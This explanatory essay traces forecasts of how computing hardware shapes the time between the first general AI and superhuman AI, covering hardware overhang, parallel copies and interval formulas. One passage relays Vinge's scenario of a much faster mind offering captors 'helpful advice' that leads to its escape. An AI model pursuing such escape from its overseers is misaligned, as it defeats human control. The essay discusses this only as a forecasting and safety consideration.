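# Hardware progress and the time between the first general AI and superhuman AI

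## What the interval is and how hardware affects it

Since the 1990s, AI forecasters have argued about how much time will pass between the first AI that can do about the full range of human intellectual work and the first that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. A common view is that this interval depends largely on computing hardware. On this view, the more hardware the world has when the first kind of AI appears, the sooner the second follows, and the less time people have to study and control what they have built.

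If a general AI about as capable as a competent person started work today in a single building full of chips, how long would it take until an AI far beyond human ability existed? Would the answer change if the world had thousands of such buildings?

The *first general AI* is also called AGI (artificial general intelligence) or human-level AI, and *superhuman AI* is also called superintelligence. The *interval* is the time between them, and *takeoff* is the progress from one to the other. *Compute* is computing power, measured in operations or in chips. Training compute is used to create a model, and inference compute is used to run it.

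The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A government could pass and revise laws during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one people would have to rely on what they had prepared beforehand.

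### Blurred end points

Both ends of the interval are hard to date. The start depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job. Expert surveys often use a lower bar. One definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) requires only that a system do most professions as well as a typical human. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) likewise sets the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks. An AI might match the median human well before employers preferred it for almost every job, and using the lower bar would lengthen the interval by the time between the two.

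"Human level" is also a poor unit of measurement. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and that each person is good at only a fairly narrow range of tasks.

AI systems are even more uneven. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% across a broad set of cognitive abilities, with strengths in some compensating for severe weaknesses in others. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 AI had constructed a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Yet they list continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience, among the abilities still missing for general AI.

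The first general AI will therefore be superhuman at many things when it arrives. Its weakest abilities will determine when that happens, and probably when superhuman AI arrives too. If continual learning is the last ability to reach human level, much of the interval may be the time it takes continual learning to go from human level to superhuman.

The end of the interval is also hard to define, because people with better tools become more capable, so the standard rises as AI improves. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by comparing AI with people who use the technology of 2010. Their superhuman AI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and must be perhaps ten times faster. That is a much higher standard than beating the best individual in each field.

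Some forecasters use narrower milestones than "general AI." *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adopts estimates from the AI Futures Project, which measures the time from an "Automated Coder" to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Others say takeoff begins before the first general AI exists, an idea that a commenter on *Taboo “compute overhang”* credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. Two forecasts of "takeoff" can therefore differ by years even when they describe the same events.

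### Faster, more, or larger

With more chips, the owners of a general AI can run it faster, run more copies of it, or train a larger system. Bostrom calls the extremes of these three options speed, collective and quality superintelligence.

Speed looks like the best use of extra hardware, because a single fast mind doesn't have to coordinate with others. *Superintelligence 5*, the guide to Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, notes that a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would finish only a bit sooner than one. In principle, minds could run much faster than ours, since Bostrom puts electronic components at ten million times the speed of neurons.

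There is much less room to speed up present language models. Such a model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. According to Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, one Nvidia H100 chip takes about 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes, which works out at 42 tokens a second. Spreading the model over more chips shortens the reading time, but the chips then have to exchange partial results, and one common kind of exchange takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte. For example, a model with 100 layers and two exchanges per layer would lose 6 milliseconds per token to these delays alone, which would limit it to about 170 tokens a second however many chips it used.

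Epoch AI finds that a model's speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth and falls roughly with the square root of its number of parameters. Chips with eight times the bandwidth therefore only double the speed, and a model four times larger runs at half the speed. Adding more chips of the same kind soon stops increasing speed. Speculative decoding, which lets the large model process several tokens in one pass, can up to double the speed again.

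Making a mind faster also helps only as much as the extra thinking improves its results. Genewein and colleagues report that today's models improve when they reason for longer but plateau fairly soon, so longer reasoning alone would not make a general AI superhuman. Some work also depends on processes outside the mind. Kevin Kelly, one of the critics whom *Superintelligence 6* cites, expects very fast thinkers to spend their time waiting for these slower processes.

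Extra hardware increases the number of copies much more directly. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, and each copy starts with all the skills and memories of the original, whereas a new human researcher takes years to train. Genewein and colleagues compare this with the chip industry, which needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up the same rate of improvement. They estimate that an AI company could multiply its artificial researchers by 20 within hours if it took the chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

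What the copies accomplish together is another matter. Computer engineers use a formula known as Amdahl's law for the gain from parallel work, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts it to AI agents. If F is the share of a task that divides among agents, N the number of agents, and E the fraction of their effort that survives the cost of coordination, then the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-F) + \frac{F}{N \cdot E}}$$

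In the worked example, a code review with F and E both at 0.8, two agents are 1.43 times as fast as one, four are 2.22 times as fast, and sixteen are 3.81 times as fast. A million would be just under five times as fast, because a fifth of the job must be done in sequence. These numbers are illustrative, and the speedup depends heavily on F, which nobody knows for AI research as a whole.

Experiments with teams of AI agents show the same dependence on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), agents that coordinated among themselves did 9.2% better than a single agent at navigating changing websites. At planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. But the teams had a fixed amount of compute, so the experiment measured the effect of dividing it among agents. An owner with more hardware could give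 every agent as much compute as the single agent had. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a milder pattern, in which efficiency per agent first rose with the size of the group and later fell as coordination overhead grew.

A more basic doubt is whether numbers can replace ability at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the usual economic models of research treat all effort as one quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli's own model separates the share of research tasks an AI can do from the amount of work it does on them. Extra copies increase only the amount, and humans must still do the tasks beyond the AI's ability. Parallel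 researchers also repeat one another's work, which is one reason growth models assume diminishing returns. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), quadrupling the compute for research only doubles its pace.

Genewein and colleagues partly disagree. They imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and find it hard to deny that such a population would count as superhuman even if no member of it did. They leave open which problems it could solve. The case seems strong for work that divides easily, but it is much weaker for the kind of discovery that has usually depended on one exceptional person.

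The remaining option is to train a larger model, the only one of the three that makes each individual mind more capable. Performance has improved roughly as a power law in model size, data and compute, so each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. Larger models also need more data, and estimates suggest that high-quality human text will run out later this decade, though AI-generated data may fill the gap. Each new model needs its own training run, and a larger model is slower and takes more compute to run, so the same chips can run fewer copies of it.

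Whether a modest gain in ability is worth so much hardware depends on how the gain is measured. *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence*, a 2017 page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, gives a made-up example in which every doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. That is a poor return in IQ points, but a mind 20 points above the smartest human might settle questions that have defeated thousands of scientists, which would be an enormous return in discoveries.

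### Where extra compute comes from

The compute available to an AI project grows when chips get cheaper, when spending on them rises, and when chips move to AI from other uses. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year over six decades, and spending about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Together these multiply compute by 3.75 a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth of the largest training runs. Most of this growth comes from spending. Over five years at these rates, cheaper chips alone would multiply compute by about 8, and spending alone by nearly 100. Budgets are also easier to cut than engineering progress is to stop, so a forecast that extends the recent past depends heavily on investors continuing to spend more.

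*Algorithmic progress*, software improvement that gives the same performance with less compute, has an effect similar to adding hardware. The DeepMind team estimate that it improves efficiency about threefold a year, and that all three factors together increase "effective compute" roughly tenfold a year. If AI systems take over the research behind algorithmic progress, it may speed itself up without new chips, a process Tadepalli and others call a *software intelligence explosion*.

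Diverting chips is the quickest way to get more compute, but the gain is limited. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* divides an AI company's compute among serving customers, research on capabilities, and research on safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* starts with 50% in capability research and 5% in safety, which leaves 45% for customers. If the company stopped serving customers and moved that 45% to capability research, compute for capability research would rise by a factor of 1.9. With the diminishing returns that paper assumes, the research would go only about 38% faster. The twentyfold increase within hours is possible only if the artificial researchers start on a twentieth of the chips or less.

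A larger jump needs hardware from outside the company. Bostrom thought a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying it. If the hardware comes from existing data centers, buying it is diversion on a larger scale and doesn't increase the world's total compute. New factories would increase the total, and Bostrom expected demand from AI to raise hardware prices, which would speed up their construction.

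### Hardware overhang

How many copies of a first general AI could run depends on how much suitable hardware already exists and how much each copy needs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software is developed. Once people repurpose that hardware, one system soon becomes many. If the software is developed while the hardware to run it is still very expensive, the first powerful AI stays rare.

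By Epoch AI's count, the world had about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. They could run 34 copies of a general AI that needed 100,000 chips, or 34,000 copies of one that needed 100. If a general AI needed all of them, only one copy could run, and it could grow only as fast as factories could make more chips. Such an AI is *hardware-limited*, because its software existed before there was enough compute to run it. An AI is *software-limited* if it appears when there is hardware to spare, because people already had the chips but lacked the right algorithm.

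A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* raises a good objection to the idea of a hardware overhang. If hardware is cheap and can partly make up for bad software, developers should have been using a lot of it long before their AI reached human level, leaving little to exploit afterwards. Another commenter replies that the right algorithm might not work at all until it is complete, so extra hardware would have been useless before then, but admits that such an abrupt change would still need explaining. Companies now make their training runs as large as they can afford, which favors the objection. The objection doesn't rule out an overhang, however, because the chips that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

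The term has also changed meaning. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that when the writer's friends were asked what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The paper calls this definition useless, arguing that very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, and prefers to ask how quickly developers could enlarge their biggest training runs. That question concerns the lead-up to the first general AI, while AI Impacts' version concerns what happens just after it arrives, when the interval begins.

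Some people conclude that developers should build general AI early, while hardware is scarce, so that the first system cannot multiply or grow quickly. Others conclude that the world should slow progress in AI, chips or both, if necessary through a *pause*, which is an agreed or imposed halt to part of AI development, such as large training runs.

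## The 1990s: faster processors as the route from human-level to superhuman AI

In the 1990s, several forecasters tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by comparing computers with the brain. Computers had doubled in power every one to two years for decades, a trend called Moore's law. By assuming this trend would continue, they could estimate when computers would match the brain and how quickly computers would then surpass it.

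In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, based largely on this trend. But nobody knew how much computing power the brain had. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. At one doubling every 18 months, those two estimates differ by about 35 years of hardware progress.

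### Matching the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, because robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it would take 10^14 operations a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls lower estimates of 10^12 in the 1970s and 10^13 in the 1980s.

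Moravec also blamed hardware for AI's past failures. From 1960 to 1990 computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers' budgets shrank so much that their programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. In the 1990s the computing power available to AI doubled every year, and machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive across the country.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, replied that Moravec's examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because progress there was so obviously limited by computing power. Those researchers had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster chips might not help. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers were given computers capable of 100 trillion operations a second overnight, but maintained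 that computing power determined the pace of progress under the conditions of the time. The concession matters for how soon superhuman AI would follow the first general AI, because some people expect a sudden abundance of hardware after the first general AI.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and calculated an upper one by counting every signal in the brain:

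$$10^{11}\ \text{neurons} \times 5\times10^{3}\ \text{synapses} \times 10^{2}\ \text{signals per second} \times 5\ \text{bits} \approx 10^{17}$$

The product is 2.5 × 10^17, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the lower bound in 2004 and the upper bound in 2015 if power doubled every 12 months, or in 2008 and 2024 if it doubled every 18. (Plain doubling from the 1997 figure gives dates up to two years earlier.) AI researchers might have to wait another decade before they could afford such machines.

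The hardware arrived on time, but general AI did not come with it. IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second in 2005, and the fastest supercomputers passed 10^17 in 2018. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that computers had passed Moravec's figure and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Vinge had expected something like this. He thought writing the software would probably involve many false starts, so thinking machines would appear only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. The estimates also covered only the compute needed to run a mind, and creating one may take far more.

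Moravec's economic reasoning proved less accurate. He argued that a machine that did a person's work would make sense only when it cost less than the person, perhaps $1,000, so AI research had to wait for cheap computers. Investors paid for enormous machines long before AI could replace most workers.

### Passing the brain

Bostrom expected human-level AI to help build better AI and its arrival to bring a jump in funding, but one of his arguments depended on neither. Even if nobody improved the software and the AI learned nothing new, after 18 months its owners could move it to hardware twice as fast, and it would think twice as fast. A few more upgrades would make it a "weak superintelligence," a mind with about the same abilities as a human brain but much greater speed.

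A tenfold speed-up takes about 3.3 doublings, which is 5 years if speed doubles every 18 months, or 3.3 years if it doubles every 12. A thousandfold speed-up takes about ten doublings, which is 15 years at the slower rate or 10 at the faster. The tenfold case is a moderate takeoff in the terms Bostrom later used. Vinge imagined the human era ending within a month or two of the first superhuman intelligence, or even a day or two, which is faster than regular hardware upgrades can produce.

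The calculation assumes that the first general AI runs at human speed on the best hardware available. If the software lagged behind the hardware, as Vinge expected, there might already be enough hardware to run it a thousand times faster, and the 15 years of upgrades would be unnecessary. Later writers cited this kind of hardware overhang as a reason to build general AI early.

### Speed and superhuman ability

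Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence covers scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills, so a mind that is only faster doesn't obviously qualify. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman, and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years would reach any human insight. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) denied that sped-up humans would be superintelligences, noting that humans dominate the planet without having the fastest neurons of any species.

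The comparison with a dog is slightly unfair, because a dog can't do science at any speed, while people can and solve more problems when they have more time. Vinge also attributes much of humanity's advantage over natural selection to speed, since people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than they could be tested in the world through evolution.

Under Google DeepMind's standard, a superhuman AI would have to do in about a year what ten thousand or more experts do in ten. Ten thousand experts put in 100,000 years of work in a decade, so a single human-level mind would have to run 100,000 times faster than a person. That takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, and assumes that one mind can replace ten thousand specialists just by thinking for longer. Five years of upgrades would produce an extraordinarily productive worker, but hardly a superhuman AI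 by this standard.

An AI might become hard to control and dangerous through speed alone, even if its best ideas were no better than a person's. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. But a millionfold speed-up would take 20 doublings, so people would have decades to prepare if it came only through upgrades at the historical rate.

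### AIs that design their own chips

Yudkowsky thought that the historical rate would not last. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* (the opening is reproduced in the blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity*), he pointed out that Moore's law describes what researchers achieve in two years of work. If the researchers are AIs that run on the chips they design, faster chips let them do that work in less calendar time. The first doubling after human-level AI would take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The series adds up to four years, at which point computing power would in theory become infinite.

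Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, put this into equations. Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the time that the researchers experience, and *s* the speed of their computers. For human researchers *y* and *t* are the same, and in suitable units Moore's law is *s* = e^*t*. For researchers who run on the chips, speed depends on the work they have done, so *s* = e^*y*, and their experienced time passes at the rate *s*:

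$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y}, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t)$$

The solution goes to infinity at the finite time *C*. Physical limits rule that out, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, but speeds could become very high before reaching those limits. We can't tell from history whether progress depends on calendar time or on researchers' time, because the two have always been equal for human researchers.

Chip engineers already used computers in their work, so some people thought this feedback was under way. Moravec reported that companies had automated more and more design steps, and that the time between new generations of computers had fallen from two years to less than nine months. The doubling time had also shrunk, from 24 months after the war to 18 in the 1980s and about 12 in the late 1990s. Yudkowsky thought the feedback was weak as long as the engineers themselves ran at human speed. He guessed that the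 doubling time would rise only from 18 months to 19 if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and fall only to 17 if they received computers from ten years in the future. One reader objected that nobody could design or simulate a modern chip on such old machines. Later data support Yudkowsky on this point. Over the long run, compute per dollar has doubled about every 20 months, and the acceleration that Moravec saw in the 1990s did not continue.

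Hanson had objected to the argument from the start. In *Re: extropians-digest*, an email to a futurists' mailing list, Hanson (1996) replied to Yudkowsky that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that it would take a more detailed argument to show that power doubles every two *subjective* years. Each doubling might need more research than the one before, and the chip industry's growing need for researchers suggests that it does.

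Factories are a further difficulty because thinking faster doesn't make concrete set, machines arrive or test wafers finish any sooner. Yudkowsky avoids the problem in his equations by assuming that robots, sensors and even the customers for the chips speed up too, and the 2008 post calls this scenario unrealistic. Yudkowsky suggested that if physical work were the bottleneck, the equation should use the rate of progress in sensors and robots instead.

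Suppose, for example, that each doubling of processor speed takes human researchers 18 months, 12 for thinking and 6 for building and testing, which can't be sped up. If the researchers' thinking speed also doubles each time, the second doubling takes 12 months, the third 9 and the fourth 7.5, but none takes less than 6.

| | Tenfold speed-up | Thousandfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 5.0 years | 15 years |
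| All of the work speeds up | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 6 of the 18 months stay fixed | 3.5 years | 7.0 years |

With full feedback, the first few doublings take up almost all of the interval, and the rise from eightfold to thousandfold takes less than five months. If 6 months of each doubling stay fixed, growth instead settles at one doubling every 6 months, which is three times the old rate but still gives people years to respond. The 6-month figure is invented, and the real one could be larger because a new chip factory takes years to build.

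By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer considered the chip loop important in practice, because an AI would prefer the investments with the fastest returns, and a new generation of chips takes years. The 2013 report compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by a tenth of a percent each hour. The second grows more than six-thousandfold in a year if the AI can keep reinvesting. Changes to the AI's own code might bring returns that quickly, and since 2023 most models of the interval have focused on feedback through software.

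### More chips instead of faster ones

Bostrom's speed argument depended on processors getting faster, but they largely stopped doing so in the 2000s. Clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, reached nearly 4 gigahertz in 2004 and has less than doubled since, because faster switching produced more heat than the chips could get rid of. Doubling every 18 months for twenty years would have multiplied clock speed by about 10,000. Manufacturers instead used smaller transistors to put more processors on each chip, and their customers connected more chips together.

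Bostrom noticed the beginning of this change in a postscript from 2000, where he observed that IBM's planned Blue Gene computer would get its power from massive parallelism. He proposed reading Moore's law as describing how much computing a given sum of money buys. That reading keeps the forecast of when computers match the brain, but it weakens the case that faster processors would then make human-level AI superhuman. If the same money buys twice as many chips, the owner of a human-level AI can run two copies, but neither necessarily thinks any faster.

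Bostrom and Yudkowsky both pointed out that brains are highly parallel, so extra processors could speed up a brain-like program until the work could not be divided any further. For present language models, the gains from adding processors start to shrink early. By Epoch AI's cube-root estimate, a tenfold speed-up requires a thousandfold increase in memory bandwidth. Even if bandwidth doubled every 18 months, that would take 15 years, three times as long as in Bostrom's calculation.

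On the other hand, the first general AI may be faster than a person from the start. In Epoch AI's single-chip example, a language model writes 42 tokens a second, or about 30 words, which is roughly twelve times as fast as a person speaks. This comparison is crude because a model may write thousands of words of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once. But if a general AI worked at a similar pace and needed no more words than a person does, it would have Bostrom's tenfold advantage as soon as it was finished, and later hardware would increase its speed only slowly.

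Later hardware would increase the number of copies of the AI much faster. Bostrom had also cited the ease of copying a trained AI as a reason to expect a short interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' minds on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, then copy the results into the robots. Such a supercomputer could also run about 1,000 of those minds at once.

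## 2008 to 2010: why a later first AI would leave a shorter interval

Between 2008 and 2010, Carl Shulman, a researcher at an AI-risk nonprofit called the Singularity Institute, argued that the later the first general AI arrives, the sooner superhuman AI will probably follow it. Because an AI is easy to copy, more hardware would make the takeoff faster, and the longer the software takes to develop, the more hardware there will be when it is ready.

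### Researchers who run on computers

Shulman began with brain emulation, a proposed technology for scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer in enough detail to reproduce the mind. In a 2008 online debate among Hanson, Shulman and Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that a project would start selling emulated workers once they cost much less than the wages of some profession. Shulman replied in the essay *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* that by then the project could also run copies of its own engineers for less than it cost to hire people. It could run the copies at high speed so they learned unfamiliar fields, then duplicate them. Expert labor would no longer be scarce, so further progress would depend on hardware.

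The essay puts this into a small model. Let *s* be the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulations, *h* the project's hardware, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Efficiency *e* depends on *s*, and knowledge grows at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = h \cdot e(s)$$

Growth would settle into a steady doubling only if *e* depended on *s* in one particular way, and the right dependence would be different for every *h*. With much less hardware, Shulman wrote, improvement would slow to a crawl, and with ten times as much it would explode. Solving the equation for time shows why hardware matters so much:

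$$t = \frac{1}{h}\int_{s_0}^{s_1}\frac{ds}{e(s)}$$

Since *h* is outside the integral, a project with ten times the hardware gets from any level of knowledge *s*₀ to any higher level *s*₁ in a tenth of the time. Shulman thought a government could supply the hardware almost at once by giving the project a large fraction of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at human speed.

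Hanson expected the first few orders of magnitude in efficiency to come easily and later gains to be hard to find. That would slow growth in *e*, but the project would still go ten times faster with ten times the hardware. The unit of knowledge is more doubtful, because the model counts a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years, and research often has to wait for earlier results.

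The model also treats hardware as fixed, so it can't show how much hardware a project would have when the first AI appeared. Shulman took up that question next with Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The hardware argument

In October 2010 the two presented a paper at a conference in Munich. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, start from an argument that they find in Moravec, Vinge and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Sandberg summarized the talk in the blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), where "singularity" means roughly what "takeoff" means here, and set out the argument like this:

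1. Moore's law will make processors as powerful as the human brain cheap, for example by 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, human-level AI will follow within 30 years.
3. Human-level AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superhuman AI.

The explosion would then come by 2070. The paper's abstract allows only two decades for the software and puts human-level AI before 2060. These dates are illustrative, but the gap they allow between hardware and software matters a great deal.

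Sandberg found the first premise fairly plausible, and was amazed by the optimism of the chip industry's latest forecasts. Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers usually attacked the second, because having a computer as powerful as a brain doesn't mean knowing how to program it. The third seemed moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and humans did not evolve to be good at AI research.

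Supporters of the second premise could point to Moravec, who argued that AI had kept pace with hardware. He expected cheap machines powerful enough for human-level AI in the 2020s. According to *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the revived hope of building a general AI rested on a similar belief that a single computer would match the brain in 20 to 30 years and that software "will not lag far behind."

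Much of the Munich talk examined whether this was true. Shulman and Sandberg found that in many fields faster hardware had only a weak effect on AI performance. It had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, and the growth of computing had drawn clever people into the field. But better software often produced larger improvements. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

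The last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can measure a billionfold improvement in intelligence. A billionfold increase in hardware is about 30 doublings. If each doubling adds the same number of points to a program's score, the whole increase adds only 30 times that number, so hardware could have caused all of the progress even if the score rose slowly. Later researchers separated the contributions of hardware and software more carefully by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

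Shulman and Sandberg explained the weak link by pointing to serial bottlenecks in AI research, meaning steps that have to happen one after another. General AI needs new algorithms, and the insights behind them are rare. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't beat a thousand people working on the same problem for ten. Researchers also have to design experiments and wait for the results before going on. If this is right, progress should be slow, uneven and hard to predict, and the software for general AI may arrive long after the hardware.

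### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

The next step in Sandberg's summary is to assume that, once somebody has the software, an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware it runs on, however its owners use that hardware.

If the first general AI is hardware-limited, it will appear as soon as anyone can afford to run it. It will probably occupy the largest machine available to researchers, such as the future equivalent of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer IBM was then building. That will leave little computing power for more copies, so the takeoff can go only about as fast as hardware grows.

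If software limits when the first general AI arrives, hardware will have improved beyond the level of the brain by then. The resulting hardware overhang makes a very rapid takeoff possible.

Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an early takeoff that at first goes no faster than Moore's law, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that was both late and smooth.

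Sandberg worried more about the sharp kind. After decades of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough, and there would be little time to make the AIs safe. The first project to succeed would also have a large advantage over the others, which would tempt all of them to cut corners on safety.

### A formula for the interval

The following formula is a simplified illustration of this argument, and not one that Shulman and Sandberg proposed. Let *H* be the year when the largest affordable machine can run one human-level AI, and *S* the year when researchers find the software, which is the same as *H* or later. Let *d* be the time in which affordable compute doubles, and *K* the multiple of one human-level AI that counts as superhuman. Then

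$$\text{interval} = \max\bigl(0,\; d\log_2 K - (S-H)\bigr)$$

The first term is the time hardware takes to grow from enough for one human-level AI to enough for *K* of them. The second is how much of that time has already passed when the software arrives. If the software arrives after there is enough hardware for *K* AIs, the interval is zero, because it can't be negative.

Computing power grew about 60% a year for several decades, or roughly a doubling every 18 months, according to a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). So *d* is 1.5 years. If a superhuman AI takes as much compute as 1,000 human-level AIs, *K* is 1,000, or about ten doublings. If the software is ready as soon as the hardware is, the interval is 15 years. If the software comes five years later, the machine can already run ten copies of the human-level AI, and the interval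 is 10 years. If it comes 15 years later, the machine can run 1,000 copies on the first day, so there is no interval.

The table gives the interval in years for different doubling times.

| Delay between hardware and software | Compute doubles every year | Every 1.5 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 years | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 years | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 years | 0 | 0 | 5 |

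Faster hardware progress also brings *H* forward, an effect the table leaves out. Suppose that computers are ten doublings away from running one human-level AI, and that researchers will find the software in 20 years regardless of hardware progress. If compute doubles every 1.5 years, the hardware is ready in year 15 and can run 1,000 copies in year 30, so the interval is the 10 years after the software arrives. If compute doubles every year, the hardware can already run 1,000 copies in year 20, and there is no interval. If it doubles every 2 years, hardware and software are both ready in year 20, and the interval is 20 years.

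In this example, adding six months to the doubling time adds ten years to the interval. If Moravec was right about how AI progresses, slower chips would also delay the software, and the gain would be smaller. A five-year delay would halve the gain.

Computing power for AI now doubles much faster than it did then, because companies spend more on chips each year. At the 3.75-fold yearly growth that Google DeepMind's estimates imply, a thousandfold increase takes only about five years. If the software came five years after the hardware, there would then be no interval. But such growth can't continue for long without enormous budgets, and if the supply grew only because prices fell, a thousandfold increase would take about 17 years.

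The hardware argument's dates allow processors to match the brain in 2040 and the software to take another 30 years. That leaves time for 20 doublings, so the successor to a machine that could run one human-level AI in 2040 could run a million. Even the two decades in Shulman and Sandberg's abstract leave room for about 10,000 copies. *H* would come even earlier on a large machine, since one with 1,000 times the power of a cheap processor can run its first human-level AI 15 years sooner. People who accept the hardware argument but expect the software near the end of its window should therefore expect almost no interval.

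We can't use the formula to predict the real interval, because *H* is too uncertain. A tenfold error in the compute needed for a human-level AI moves *H* by five years. Moravec's estimate for the brain and Bostrom's upper estimate differ by a factor of 1,000, which moves *H* by 15 years, the length of the whole interval in the basic example. AI Impacts gave a 30% chance that hardware had already passed human level, a 45% chance that it would do so by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would do so later. Those odds are for hardware that costs no more than a human worker, so the largest affordable machine would probably reach human level sooner. Even if we knew exactly when the software would arrive, we couldn't say whether it would come before or after the hardware.

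### What earlier software changes

The date of superhuman AI is the year of the software plus the interval. In the formula that comes to

$$\text{year of superhuman AI} = \max(S,\; H + d\log_2 K)$$

Suppose that hardware can first run a human-level AI in 2030, that superhuman AI needs 1,000 times as much compute, and that compute doubles every 1.5 years. Hardware can then run superhuman AI in 2045. If researchers find the software for general AI in 2030, people have 15 years to study it before superhuman AI arrives, but if they find it in 2040, people have only 5.

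When hardware alone sets the pace, finding the software earlier lengthens the interval between the first general AI and superhuman AI, but doesn't change when superhuman AI arrives. The proposal to hasten AI software is based on this result. Its appeal is that people would have the same number of years to prepare for superhuman AI, but could spend more of them working with a real general AI instead of guessing what one would be like.

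The result holds only if the software arrives before 2045. If it would otherwise arrive in 2060, getting it in 2050 instead brings superhuman AI ten years closer but leaves the interval at zero, so on this argument people lose ten years of preparation for no benefit. A strategy of speeding up software therefore depends on knowing roughly when the hardware for superhuman AI will be ready.

### If AIs improve the software

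The formula leaves out software improvements after the first general AI. That is a big omission, since Shulman's own 2008 model was about emulated researchers who improve their software on fixed hardware.

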